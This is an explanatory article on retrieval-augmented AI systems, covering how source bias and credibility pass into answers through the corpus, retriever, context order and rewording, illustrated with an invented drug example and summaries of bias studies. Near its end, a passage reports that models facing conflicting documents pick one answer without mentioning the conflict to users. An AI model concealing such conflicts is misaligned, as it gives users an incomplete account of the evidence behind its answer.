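# Source credibility and inherited bias in AI systems that take their facts from documents

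## What does it mean for an AI system to take its facts from documents?

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that fit the question, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer from those passages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Mistakes, omissions and slants in the writer's favour can all pass from the documents into the answer. A slant that reaches an answer this way is *inherited bias*.

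### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks a medical RAG system whether Relomine, an invented drug, prevents migraines.

The system can fetch only from its *corpus*, the collection of documents it can search. Here the corpus might hold journal articles, regulators' files and a newspaper archive. Software has already cut every document into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.

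The *retriever* picks passages from the corpus. It usually relies on an *embedder*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The embedder processes the passages in advance and the question when it arrives. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies each number in the question's list by the matching number in the passage's list and adds up the products. It then selects the passages with the highest totals; Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten per question. The total measures how well a passage fits the question, but doesn't account for who wrote the passage or how careful they were.

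Some systems then run a *reranker*, a second program that reorders the fetched passages before the model reads them. Lewis and colleagues did not use one, but the order of passages can matter a good deal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, sets of passages about different people or things that shared a name. They then measured how much each passage raised the probability of the model's summary. The first passage accounted for 69% of the effect.

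The passages have now reached the *context*, the text in front of the model when it answers. In the original system, the model worked out how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and the software combined the results:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

To find the probability of an answer, the system multiplies each fetched passage's weight, which comes from the retriever's scores, by the probability of the answer given that passage, then adds the results. If one passage has a weight of 0.6 and makes "yes" 90% probable, while another has a weight of 0.4 and makes it 20% probable, the probability of "yes" is 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. Each document therefore counted in proportion to how well it fit the question. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes what has since become the standard arrangement, in which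 the system puts the question and all the fetched passages into a template and gives them to the model as one text. This arrangement has no explicit weights, so how much each document counts depends on how the model processes the whole text.

Finally, the model writes its answer, often with citations. A citation lets the reader find the passage behind a sentence, but it does not show that the passage is credible or that the model read it correctly. In the lecture *Large Language Models in 2025*, the computer scientist Christopher Manning illustrated the second problem with legal research tools that fetched real documents and still produced false statements.

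### Agents and knowledge graphs

A plain RAG system searches once, while the "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and others search repeatedly. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such tools, describes how the agent splits the question into smaller ones, fetches and reads sources, revises its notes, and continues until it can write a report. These agents also search the live, open web, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes, whereas a RAG system may have a fixed corpus. The people who build a fixed corpus can choose what goes into it, but anyone can publish a page on the web, so much depends on which pages the search tool returns.

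Another variant rewrites the documents before anyone asks a question. Edge and colleagues designed GraphRAG to answer questions that a few passages can't, such as what the main themes of a whole collection are. A language model reads every passage and extracts people, organisations and other entities, along with the relationships between them. These form a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are entities and the lines joining them are relationships. One of their examples is a made-up news item about a chipmaker, NeoChip, which Quantum Systems bought in 2016 and which has just gone public. The model infers that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it became publicly traded, although the news item does not put it that way.

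When the same relationship appears repeatedly, the software makes the line between the two entities heavier. Ten newspapers that copy one press release could therefore outweigh a single reporter who checked it. Detecting this requires the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and how it reached the system. Some designers want knowledge stores to keep this record for everything they contain, as Eric Drexler proposes in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025).

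### Credible and biased at once

A *source* is the outlet, agency, journal, company or person responsible for a document. It is easy to identify for a printed newspaper, but harder for anything that passes along other people's texts. In their research review *Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson (2007) observed that search engines and news filters blur the line between source, message and medium because they rework material they did not originate. A reader of an AI answer may well mistake the assistant for the source.

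Falsehood is a property of a single claim, whereas *bias* is a systematic skew in what a text selects, stresses or asserts, so a biased text may contain no false sentences. A source's interest in the outcome is a fact about its situation, and it gives readers a reason to check the source's claims without showing that any are wrong. *Source credibility* is how far a source deserves to be believed on a given subject. A good record on that subject is evidence of credibility, and it makes an error in the source's next document less likely but does not rule one out.

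The Relomine question shows how these come apart. Imagine a trial with 300 patients on the drug and 300 on a placebo. After twelve weeks the patients on Relomine have 1.5 fewer migraine days a month than the others. After six months the difference has shrunk to 0.3 days, and 45 patients on the drug have given up because of dizziness, against ten on the placebo. The corpus holds three documents about it:

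- A journal article by researchers whom the maker of Relomine paid. They report the twelve-week result correctly, add (truthfully) that most patients tolerated the drug well, and leave out the six-month result.
- An assessment by the medicines regulator, with both results and the number of patients who gave up.
- A story in a local newspaper. The reporter, who has nothing to gain either way, misread a chart and wrote that Relomine cuts migraines in half.

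The only false claim comes from a writer with no stake in the drug. The researchers funded by its maker got every number right, and suppose that outside statisticians checked their earlier trials and found those figures sound as well. The researchers' article is both credible and biased. It deserves belief about the effect at twelve weeks, but it is misleading on its own about whether to take Relomine for a year.

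A filter for false statements would remove the newspaper story but keep the article. If the retriever then doesn't select the regulator's assessment, the system will answer, with an accurate citation, that Relomine reduces migraines by 1.5 days a month and that most patients tolerate it well. The system may not even be able to add a warning, because journals commonly print the funding statement at the end of an article, and software that splits articles into 100-word passages can retrieve the result without that statement.

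### Where the study of credibility comes from

How much people believe a source is a separate question from how much they should, and psychologists have studied the first question for much longer. Rieh and Danielson trace the idea to Aristotle's remarks on *ethos*, or persuasion through the speaker's character, and treat the work of Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale as the landmark in its systematic study.

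Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles under different names. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine carried either the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students considered trustworthy, or that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% did. There were four such topics. Each article also came in two versions, for and against, with essentially the same facts and a different emphasis and conclusion. (That the experimenters could write them at all is a fair demonstration that slant needs no falsehood.)

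The students learned the facts equally well under either kind of name, but a net 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position when it carried a trusted name, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, with a net change of roughly 12% for trusted names and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. The main analysis covered only 61 Yale students, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

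Half a century later, B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng took up the question for computers in a 1999 conference paper and a companion article, *Credibility and Computing Technology*. They described credibility as a perceived quality, based mainly on trustworthiness and expertise, and distinguished several grounds for it. *Presumed credibility* rests on general assumptions about a type of source. For example, people assume that friends tell the truth and that car salespeople may not. *Reputed credibility* rests on what third parties report, such as a magazine's test of tax software. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives a web address ending in .org as an example of the first and a website's award from *PC Magazine* as an example of the second. People also judge by appearance and by their own experience. Travellers may learn only after a while that an information kiosk lists only restaurants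 that pay its owner, though every entry is correct.

Users can misjudge credibility in two ways, which the companion article calls a "gullibility error", when they believe a product that does not deserve it, and an "incredulity error", when they reject one that does. Machines can make both errors too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) applied the concepts of presumed and reputed credibility to language models. To test presumed credibility, they set types of source against each other, such as a government agency against a social media user. To test reputed credibility, they varied a newspaper's circulation or an account's number of followers.

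### Why systems fetch documents at all

A language model can answer many questions without looking anything up, using what it absorbed in training. This is called its *parametric knowledge*, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues point out that developers cannot easily revise or extend this knowledge, that people cannot readily inspect where an answer came from, and that models relying on it produce "hallucinations", which are fluent but unsupported statements.

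Fetching documents helped the model invent fewer facts. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from their RAG system and one from BART, the same kind of language model without the retriever. The evaluators judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue in 7.1%. Fetching also let the team update the system's answers without retraining the model. They listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held them. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly when its corpus was the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it was the 2018 Wikipedia. When corpus and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. These were small models by later standards, but Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented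 Generation Techniques*, still give invented facts and outdated answers as the reasons for adopting RAG.

A model given documents still draws on its parametric knowledge. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where none of the fetched passages contained it. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between two documents, or between a document and the model's parametric knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) also includes conflicts within the parametric knowledge itself. A model trained before the regulator approved Relomine may have learned that the drug is experimental, while the fetched assessment shows that it is on sale. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes such new information as a common cause of conflict with parametric knowledge. Schuster and colleagues list ambiguous names, outdated pages and false or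 misleading information as causes of conflict between documents.

Yang and colleagues built a test of conflicts between documents, only some of which have a right answer. One part paired a scientific claim with genuine evidence from research abstracts and contrary evidence that GPT-5 had written in the same style, including citations to experiments. Across the conflicts involving misinformation, GPT-5 was the most accurate of seven models, at 61.5%. In another part, the documents held opposing views on political and social questions, such as whether social media companies should verify their users' identity. Fact-checking cannot settle these questions, so a good answer sets out every position without favouring one.

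Lewis and colleagues conceded in their original paper that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias". This matters because the system's answers depend on its documents. In their test with the world leaders, the same model gave different answers when its operators gave it different documents, as the design intended. The newer documents were also more accurate for the present day, but the mechanism does not require the documents to be accurate. A system that fetches only the journal article on Relomine will answer from what the article's authors chose to report.

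## How does bias in the documents reach the answer?

A biased document can affect an answer only if the corpus contains it, the retriever selects it and the model uses it. Each of these steps can also add bias or offset bias from an earlier step, so an answer may be more biased than its documents, less biased, or biased in the opposite direction.

### What the corpus contains

To isolate the effect of the corpus, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, kept the questions and the models fixed and changed only the documents the models retrieved from. They gathered 64,142 sentences from datasets that pair a stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", with its reverse. From these they built three corpora, one of stereotypes, one of reversed stereotypes and one with both. Many of the test questions left out information needed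 to answer them. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary, when the only justified answer is that nobody can tell.

The bias score on these questions is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones. Adding ten sentences from the stereotype corpus to the context raised the score on gender questions in all 16 models. It rose from −0.45 to 12.21 for the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions), and from 2.12 to 9.67 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The reversed corpus lowered the score in 13 of the 16. Sentences such as one about women drivers changed the answers even though they give no evidence about who the secretary was. The corpus made much less difference when the question supplied that evidence (the man was responsible for taking the notes).

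Few real collections consist of one-line stereotypes, so these effect sizes do not carry over to ordinary systems. The result still shows that a model with almost no measurable bias of its own can take on the bias of its documents.

### What the retriever picks

A retriever takes the passages closest to the question rather than a fair sample of the corpus, so its results may be more biased than the corpus as a whole. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this with a corpus of Wikipedia biographies and questions such as which of Plato and Susanne Langer did philosophical work that had impact. They scored bias from −1, where every document is about a man, to 1, where every document is about a woman. The corpus scored −0.491, or about three men for every woman. The retriever's top-ranked documents scored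 −0.8, or nine men for every woman. On a second corpus, with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, the retriever leaned slightly liberal, at −0.12.

The share of slanted documents a system retrieves does not fully predict how biased its answers will be. Zhang and colleagues compared three retrievers on their mixed corpus. BM25, which matches keywords and uses no embedder, retrieved the smallest share of stereotypes, 46%, but led to the highest bias scores in four of the five models tested.

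### A linear model

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, proposed a simple formula for how the bias of the fetched documents combines with the model's own:

R_b = s · E_b + L_b + ε

They measured every bias on the same scale, as an average score between −1 and 1 over all questions. A document or answer scores 1 if it is about a woman (or takes a conservative view), −1 if it is about a man (or takes a liberal view), and 0 if it fits both or neither.

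- R_b is the bias of the whole system's answers, with a fetched document in the context.
- E_b is the bias of the documents that the retriever ranks first. It includes any skew in the corpus, since the retriever can pick only what is there.
- L_b is the bias of the model's answers when it gets no document.
- s is the sensitivity, or how far the answers move when the documents move by one unit. At 0 the documents' bias has no effect, and at 1 the answers shift by as much as the documents do.
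- ε is whatever remains, which Kim and colleagues put down to such things as poor or irrelevant documents.

The team tested the formula on 145 questions that a man's or a woman's name could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and on 200 political questions that each offered one liberal and one conservative answer. Either kind of answer could be correct, so the test separates bias from error. They retrained a small embedder of 109 million parameters into 120 versions, 60 per topic, which favoured documents about women or with conservative views to varying degrees. They then chose 20 versions per topic that covered the whole range of bias and connected each to six open models from 2024: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Each of the resulting 240 systems fetched one document per question.

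For all six models, the bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the documents. The models were all highly sensitive to gender bias in the documents but less sensitive to political bias, and their sensitivity to political bias varied a good deal.

Kim and colleagues report two pairs of retriever and answer bias for each model, enough to calculate the slope of a line between them. (The slope calculation is the writer's own.) On politics, the original retriever had a bias of −0.43. With it, the answers of Llama 405B, the largest model, had a bias of −0.47, and they reached 0 with a retriever at 0.04. The answers of Llama 8B, the smallest in the family, had a bias of −0.50 with the original retriever and reached 0 with a retriever at 0.40.

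Llama 405B: s = 0.47 / 0.47 = 1.0

Llama 8B: s = 0.50 / 0.83 ≈ 0.6

If the documents become 0.1 more conservative, the large model's answers move by 0.1 and the small model's by 0.06. Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models follow both instructions and context more closely.

If the documents were neutral on average, the same lines would put the answers at −0.04 for Llama 405B and −0.24 for Llama 8B. In the formula, this value is L_b + ε. Without documents, the two models scored −0.81 and −0.85, so ε must be about +0.77 and +0.61 respectively, which is very large for a noise term. If ε were zero, the formula would put Llama 405B at −0.43 − 0.81 = −1.24 with the original retriever, which is off the scale.

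So ε is a steady correction that cancels most of L_b, not random noise around the model's own bias. This suggests that a document largely replaces the model's political lean rather than simply adding to it. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it included an instruction to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". The gender prompt had no such instruction, and there the same calculation for Llama 8B gives −0.37 with neutral documents, much closer to its −0.52 without any. The straight line still describes the results, but a developer can't predict a system's bias by testing the model and the retriever separately and adding up the results, because the constant in the formula has to be measured with documents in place.

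### Why a neutral retriever was not the best one

If the aim is an answer bias of zero, the formula gives the retriever bias that achieves it:

E_b = −(L_b + ε) / s

For the answers to be neutral, the retriever has to lean against whatever bias remains when the documents are neutral. With a neutral retriever, Llama 8B's answers on politics would have a bias of −0.24. Offsetting that takes a retriever bias of 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.40, or seven conservative documents for every three liberal ones if each document takes a side. On gender, the three Llama models needed retrievers that leaned towards women by 0.32 to 0.38. On politics, a nearly neutral retriever was enough for Llama 405B.

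Some models have a bias that no retriever can offset. If a model had a sensitivity of 0.2 and a remaining bias of −0.4, the retriever would need a bias of 2, twice the possible maximum. Kim and colleagues found this problem in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political lean and very low sensitivity. Choosing at random among the top documents changed little, because even the eight best-ranked documents mostly leaned the same way.

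Retraining did little harm to search quality. On standard search tasks, the original embedder scored 0.526, and the best-balancing versions scored between 0.481 and 0.528. The political labels are a weaker part of the study. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which way each document leaned, and it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the political E_b depends on labels that people dispute.

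### Several documents, in order

Most systems fetch more than one document, and the first can outweigh all the others, as it did in the test by Yang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula by giving each position in the context its own weight:

R_b = w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + … + w_k·E_k + L_b + ε

Here E₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that place, and k is the number of documents. Suppose a model has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and a remaining bias of −0.1. With conservative documents first and liberal ones second, the answers come out at 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. With the same documents in the opposite order, they come out at −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.4. (These numbers are invented, but they show how order alone can change which side an answer favours.)

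To estimate the real weights, Zhao and colleagues split the corpus in two by side and had a reranker fill each position from one half or the other with a set probability. *ReFaRAG* had introduced this reranker for a single document, as an alternative that needs less compute than retraining the embedder. The new study ran 36 combinations of bias by position with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. It tested each document count on four open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) for both gender and political bias, which makes 24 settings. The team fitted the weights on four fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the rest.

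By their count, the formula predicted the bias of unseen combinations in 17 of the 24 settings. On politics, it accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in the answers' bias. On gender, it did about as well with two documents but was less reliable with more, and the figure fell to 40% for Gemma with five.

The weights differed by model and by topic. Llama gave most weight to the early documents on both topics. Qwen weighted the documents fairly evenly on politics but gave more weight to the later ones on gender. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. With five documents on gender, a few weights were negative, meaning that a document about a woman in that position made a man's name slightly more likely. The formula can capture this effect but can't explain it, because it treats each document's influence as independent of the others.

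In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the bias score rose sharply with the first three slanted documents, then levelled off or fell once there were more than five, probably because the extra documents were less relevant to the question.

### The same model, better on one topic and worse on the other

Before adjusting anything, Zhao and colleagues measured the bias of the four models with and without ordinary retrieval. Fetching one document reduced Llama's political bias from −0.72 to −0.30 but increased its gender bias from −0.073 to −0.8. The retriever accounts for both changes. Its political documents were almost balanced, which pulled a liberal model towards the middle, while nine out of ten of its biographies were about men, which pulled an even-handed model to the male side. Whether retrieval reduces bias therefore depends on how the documents compare with the model's own bias, so a developer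 who tests one topic learns little about how retrieval will affect another.

Refusals complicate the comparison. Developers train models to decline some sensitive questions, but here a single document removed most of the refusals. Without documents, Gemma declined to answer 89% of the political questions and 97% of the gender questions, and Mistral declined all of the gender questions. With one document, Gemma's refusals dropped to about 15% on both topics and Mistral's to 1% or less.

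A refusal counts as zero on the bias scale, so a model that never answers looks unbiased. Gemma's political bias score without documents was only −0.10, but it answered just 22 of the 200 questions, and the score implies that 21 of those answers were liberal. With one document, its score looks worse, at −0.165, although its answers were far more evenly divided.

Zhao and colleagues count an even split as unbiased because they wrote their questions so that both answers would be equally plausible. They state that this target is a feature of their test and not a general requirement. Most questions don't have two equally plausible answers. The question of whether Relomine still works after six months, for example, has a correct answer, and a system that gave equal weight to the company-funded article and the regulator would misinform its readers.

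### FARO: choosing documents by their predicted effect

A developer who knows the weights can also use the formula to choose documents for a target level of bias in the answer. Zhao and colleagues built a method called FARO (Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization), which looks for the most relevant set of documents whose predicted answer bias stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

The difficulty is that bias is an average over all questions, so the best choice for one question depends on the choices for all the others. FARO avoids this by adjusting the score of each document separately:

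adjusted score = relevance − (μ / number of questions) × w_p × a

In this formula, a is 1 or −1 depending on the document's side, w_p is the weight of the position the document would occupy, and μ sets how strongly the method favours one side. A document in an influential position gets a larger adjustment. For a fixed μ, software can find the best arrangement for each question separately. FARO does this for 81 values of μ, predicts the bias each would produce, and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is within the limit.

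When the team ran the chosen documents through the models, the measured bias was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of 24 settings. With five documents on politics, Llama's bias went from −0.25 to 0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. Gender bias was harder to reduce because the corpus had fewer biographies of women. With two documents, Llama's gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, but the relevance score fell to 0.89, where 1 is the score for the most relevant documents available.

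For Gemma, the formula wrongly predicted that answers on politics were already within the limit, so FARO did not correct them. Their bias stayed between −0.13 and −0.16, and the relevance score of exactly 1 indicates that FARO left the top documents in place.

FARO also needs every document labelled as belonging to one of two sides. That suits an experiment with liberal and conservative statements better than a corpus on migraine drugs, where the useful distinctions are who ran a study, how long it lasted and what it left out. A reranker can also order documents by source credibility, but this requires a different kind of score.

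### Slant in free text

All the results so far come from short answers that a program can count. A system that writes paragraphs can pass on a slant through its word choice and emphasis without choosing a side, and researchers have found this harder to measure.

Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied how bias passes from documents to answers, using 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards. The team looked for groups of words that tend to occur together, and a linguist interpreted these groups as distinct ways of writing about the subject, or *discourses*. One discourse endorsed disputed drugs, and another used apparently rigorous statistics to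 suggest that those drugs reduced deaths. The team kept six discourses, with five typical articles for each.

Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B) then answered questions with and without passages from these articles. The researchers scored how closely the answers matched the articles in meaning, with 1 as the closest possible match. With passages, the average score rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for the discourse on disputed drugs and from 0.80 to 0.88 for the statistical discourse, but it barely changed for two of the six discourses.

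These figures are weaker evidence of inherited bias than they may seem. The prompt told the models to use only the retrieved passages, so some increase was inevitable. Similarity also doesn't measure agreement, since an answer that describes the case for hydroxychloroquine and rejects it will share many words with an article that makes the case. The study shows that the language of the documents reaches the answer, but not how often a model that reads a bad article endorses its conclusion.

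One pair of answers shows a change of position that the documents did not cause. Without any passages, Gemini first wrote that trials had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. The researchers then gave it a description of the discourse on disputed drugs, with its typical vocabulary, and told it to reflect these in its answer. This time Gemini wrote that the combination "has shown promise". Whoever writes the instructions can therefore slant an answer without changing the documents.

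In a July 2026 follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues tested whether randomness in the writing makes a difference. Language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick something other than the most likely next one. The researchers ran the same four models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Retrieved passages made the answers more similar to the articles at every temperature. With passages, similarity was generally lowest at 0.1, the least random setting, but the differences were small. Qwen, the model that followed the articles most closely, scored above 0.85 for similarity in meaning throughout and peaked at 0.864.

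The follow-up also tested a prompt that told GPT-4o mini to remain strictly neutral and not to adopt the discourse. The prompt reduced similarity in wording more than similarity in meaning. A neutral tone may therefore be easier to obtain than neutral content, although the team notes that similarity scores may not be enough to judge this and human readers may need to check.

### What the model keeps and rewords

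The model also changes the material it reads without being asked to. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models they tested, and that the models gave extra prominence to the earlier parts of the text in 10.12% of cases.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with fewer models, describes the method in detail. The researchers took 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. Most changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, about one summary in ten changed a negative text to neutral, and about one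 in twelve changed a neutral text to negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Summaries rarely changed a positive text to negative or a negative text to positive (about 2% or less for each model).

Even mild changes may matter to readers. The published paper reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The shifts in the earlier version mostly toned down praise, which would not be expected to increase purchases, so sentiment labels probably miss part of what influences a buyer.

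Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for framing, which is subtler than sentiment. A text *frames* an event when its choice of words or facts favours one interpretation. In their example, a human-written summary reports that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries fit the facts, but only the system's presents the sales as a scandal.

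The two researchers applied this test to 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from small 2019 models to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary framed its subject, and the researchers corrected the totals using expert labels for 320 of the summaries. Human-written summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Nearly all of the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did on health and science. Models with extra training on human-written summaries of this kind framed stories less often. The labels record only whether a summary frames its subject, so they can't show whether the models favour a particular side.

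These findings mean that a slanted answer is harder to trace to its source. If an answer about Relomine calls the drug a breakthrough, the word may come from the company-funded article or the model may have added it, and only a comparison with the passages can show which. Rewording can also reduce bias. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 condense the stereotyped sentences into a neutral summary before another step produced the answer, its bias score fell from 14.53 to 6.38. The score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell less, from 24.01 to 18.30.

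### What a knowledge graph leaves out

A system that turns its documents into a knowledge graph rewords them before anyone asks a question, and more drastically than a summary does. In the simplest kind of graph, each entry has only three parts: a thing, a relationship and another thing. The twelve-week result in the journal article on Relomine becomes:

Relomine → reduces → migraine

The entry omits the size of the effect, the comparison with a placebo and the twelve weeks. It also omits the article, so nobody can use the entry to find out that the drug's maker had paid the researchers. The cautious sentence "Relomine may reduce migraines" would produce the same entry, because the three parts leave no room for "may". The newspaper's false claim that the drug cuts migraines in half would also produce it. If the software strengthens an entry each time it finds it again, as GraphRAG does with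 repeated relationships, the misread chart counts as support for the trial.

The six-month result in the regulator's file might become a graph entry stating that Relomine has little effect on migraine, which appears to contradict the first entry. Both results are correct, but for different lengths of treatment. If the entries omit those lengths, a model that reads the graph gets contradictory claims from documents that did not conflict.

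Knowledge graphs also have biases that come from how people build them. In the doctoral dissertation *On Knowledge in AI*, Kraft (2025) reviewed the research on social bias in knowledge graphs and found only 18 publications. They reported the same kinds of bias that researchers find in language models, and traced them to an unrepresentative set of contributors, the contributors' misjudgements, and the software that extracts facts from text. Developers sometimes add a graph to a language model hoping to make it more objective. Kraft examined this practice with Wikidata, the public, volunteer-maintained graph that accompanies Wikipedia, and found that the models were still biased.

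A designer can prevent much of the loss by storing the document, the exact sentence, the date, the conditions and the degree of certainty with each entry. This makes the graph larger and the extraction harder, and the details help only if the system also gives them to the model when it answers. If the designer leaves out the source, no later step can give the regulator more weight than the newspaper, because the graph does not record which one made the claim.

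## Which sources do language models favour when left to themselves?

A RAG system can label each passage it gives the model with an outlet's name or web address, and the model's answer can then depend on the label as well as the text. A *source preference* is a model's tendency to favour the same content more under one source's name than under another's. If the developer has not decided how much weight each source should get, the weight depends on the model's training.

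### Signs of credibility in the text

Early evidence suggested that credibility had little effect on which sources models favoured. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web passages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage from each side and recorded which one its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and then edited passages to see what changed the win rate.

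Wan and colleagues found that adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a passage either made no difference to its win rate or lowered it slightly. The win rate rose when the passage opened with a statement that it was about the question. A passage's similarity to the question also predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4. The researchers left out web addresses and publication dates, so they tested signs of credibility in the prose but not the names of sources.

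In a more recent experiment, models gave much more weight to a source when its prose showed signs of rigour. For *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and one disagreed with the other three. When the dissenting source gave only a number, the six models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, mostly ignored it. When it also described a plausible method, the models moved most of the way to its estimate.

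Adding statistics moved the models further, even when the statistics were impossible. One source reported a survey of 2,400 people with an impossibly narrow margin of error, spanning only 0.06 percentage points in total. When the models reviewed that claim on its own, they identified the error at least 95% of the time. In the thread, however, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The tasks in the two studies differ too much to show that models changed between 2024 and 2026, but the newer result means a document can gain influence by looking rigorous.

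### Invented facts from invented sources

To isolate the effect of a source's name from what models already know, Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, with each pair disagreeing about one detail, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to fictional government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

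The measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If A is then attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 70%, the model prefers the agency by 15 percentage points. Subtracting the starting value removes any preference for the answer itself. The team also showed every pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position.

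Every model favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked as having none. The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, with private people and social media users close together. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

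Some of these preferences are small. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, having a source mattered far more than which source it was. The model's preference for a government agency was 29.6 points over no source, but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

A person reading two contradictory tables with no sources has no basis for choosing between them and should decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The exceptions were mostly larger models, such as Qwen 2.5 32B at 59% and Llama 3.1 70B at 44%. Naming the sources changed these probabilities only a little in most models, and the order of preference stayed the same for 11 models.

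In ordinary use, a model may choose between conflicting sources without telling the user. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes models that receive two long documents with incompatible answers and give one answer without mentioning the other. Noticing a conflict, choosing a side and telling the user about it are separate steps.

### Repetition against authority

Real collections often contain the same claim many times. Schuster and colleagues tested how this interacts with source preference by setting one government table against a contrary claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

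- Two different users each posted the claim, and the model saw two identical tables, one under each name. This moved the models' preference by an average of 33.90 points towards the users, compared with one table on each side.
- The same two users stood behind the claim, but the model saw only one table with both names above it. The preference moved by 6.17 points.
- One user posted the claim, and the model saw that user's table twice. The preference moved by 30.04 points.

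Two people who agree are usually better evidence than one, but one person repeating a claim adds no evidence. A model that weighed the number of supporters would therefore respond to a second user, with or without a separate table, and ignore a second copy from the same user. Instead, a second copy from the same user had almost as much effect on these models as a second user with a separate table, while a second user without a second copy had little effect. Both layouts with a repeated table led all 13 models to favour social media over the government.

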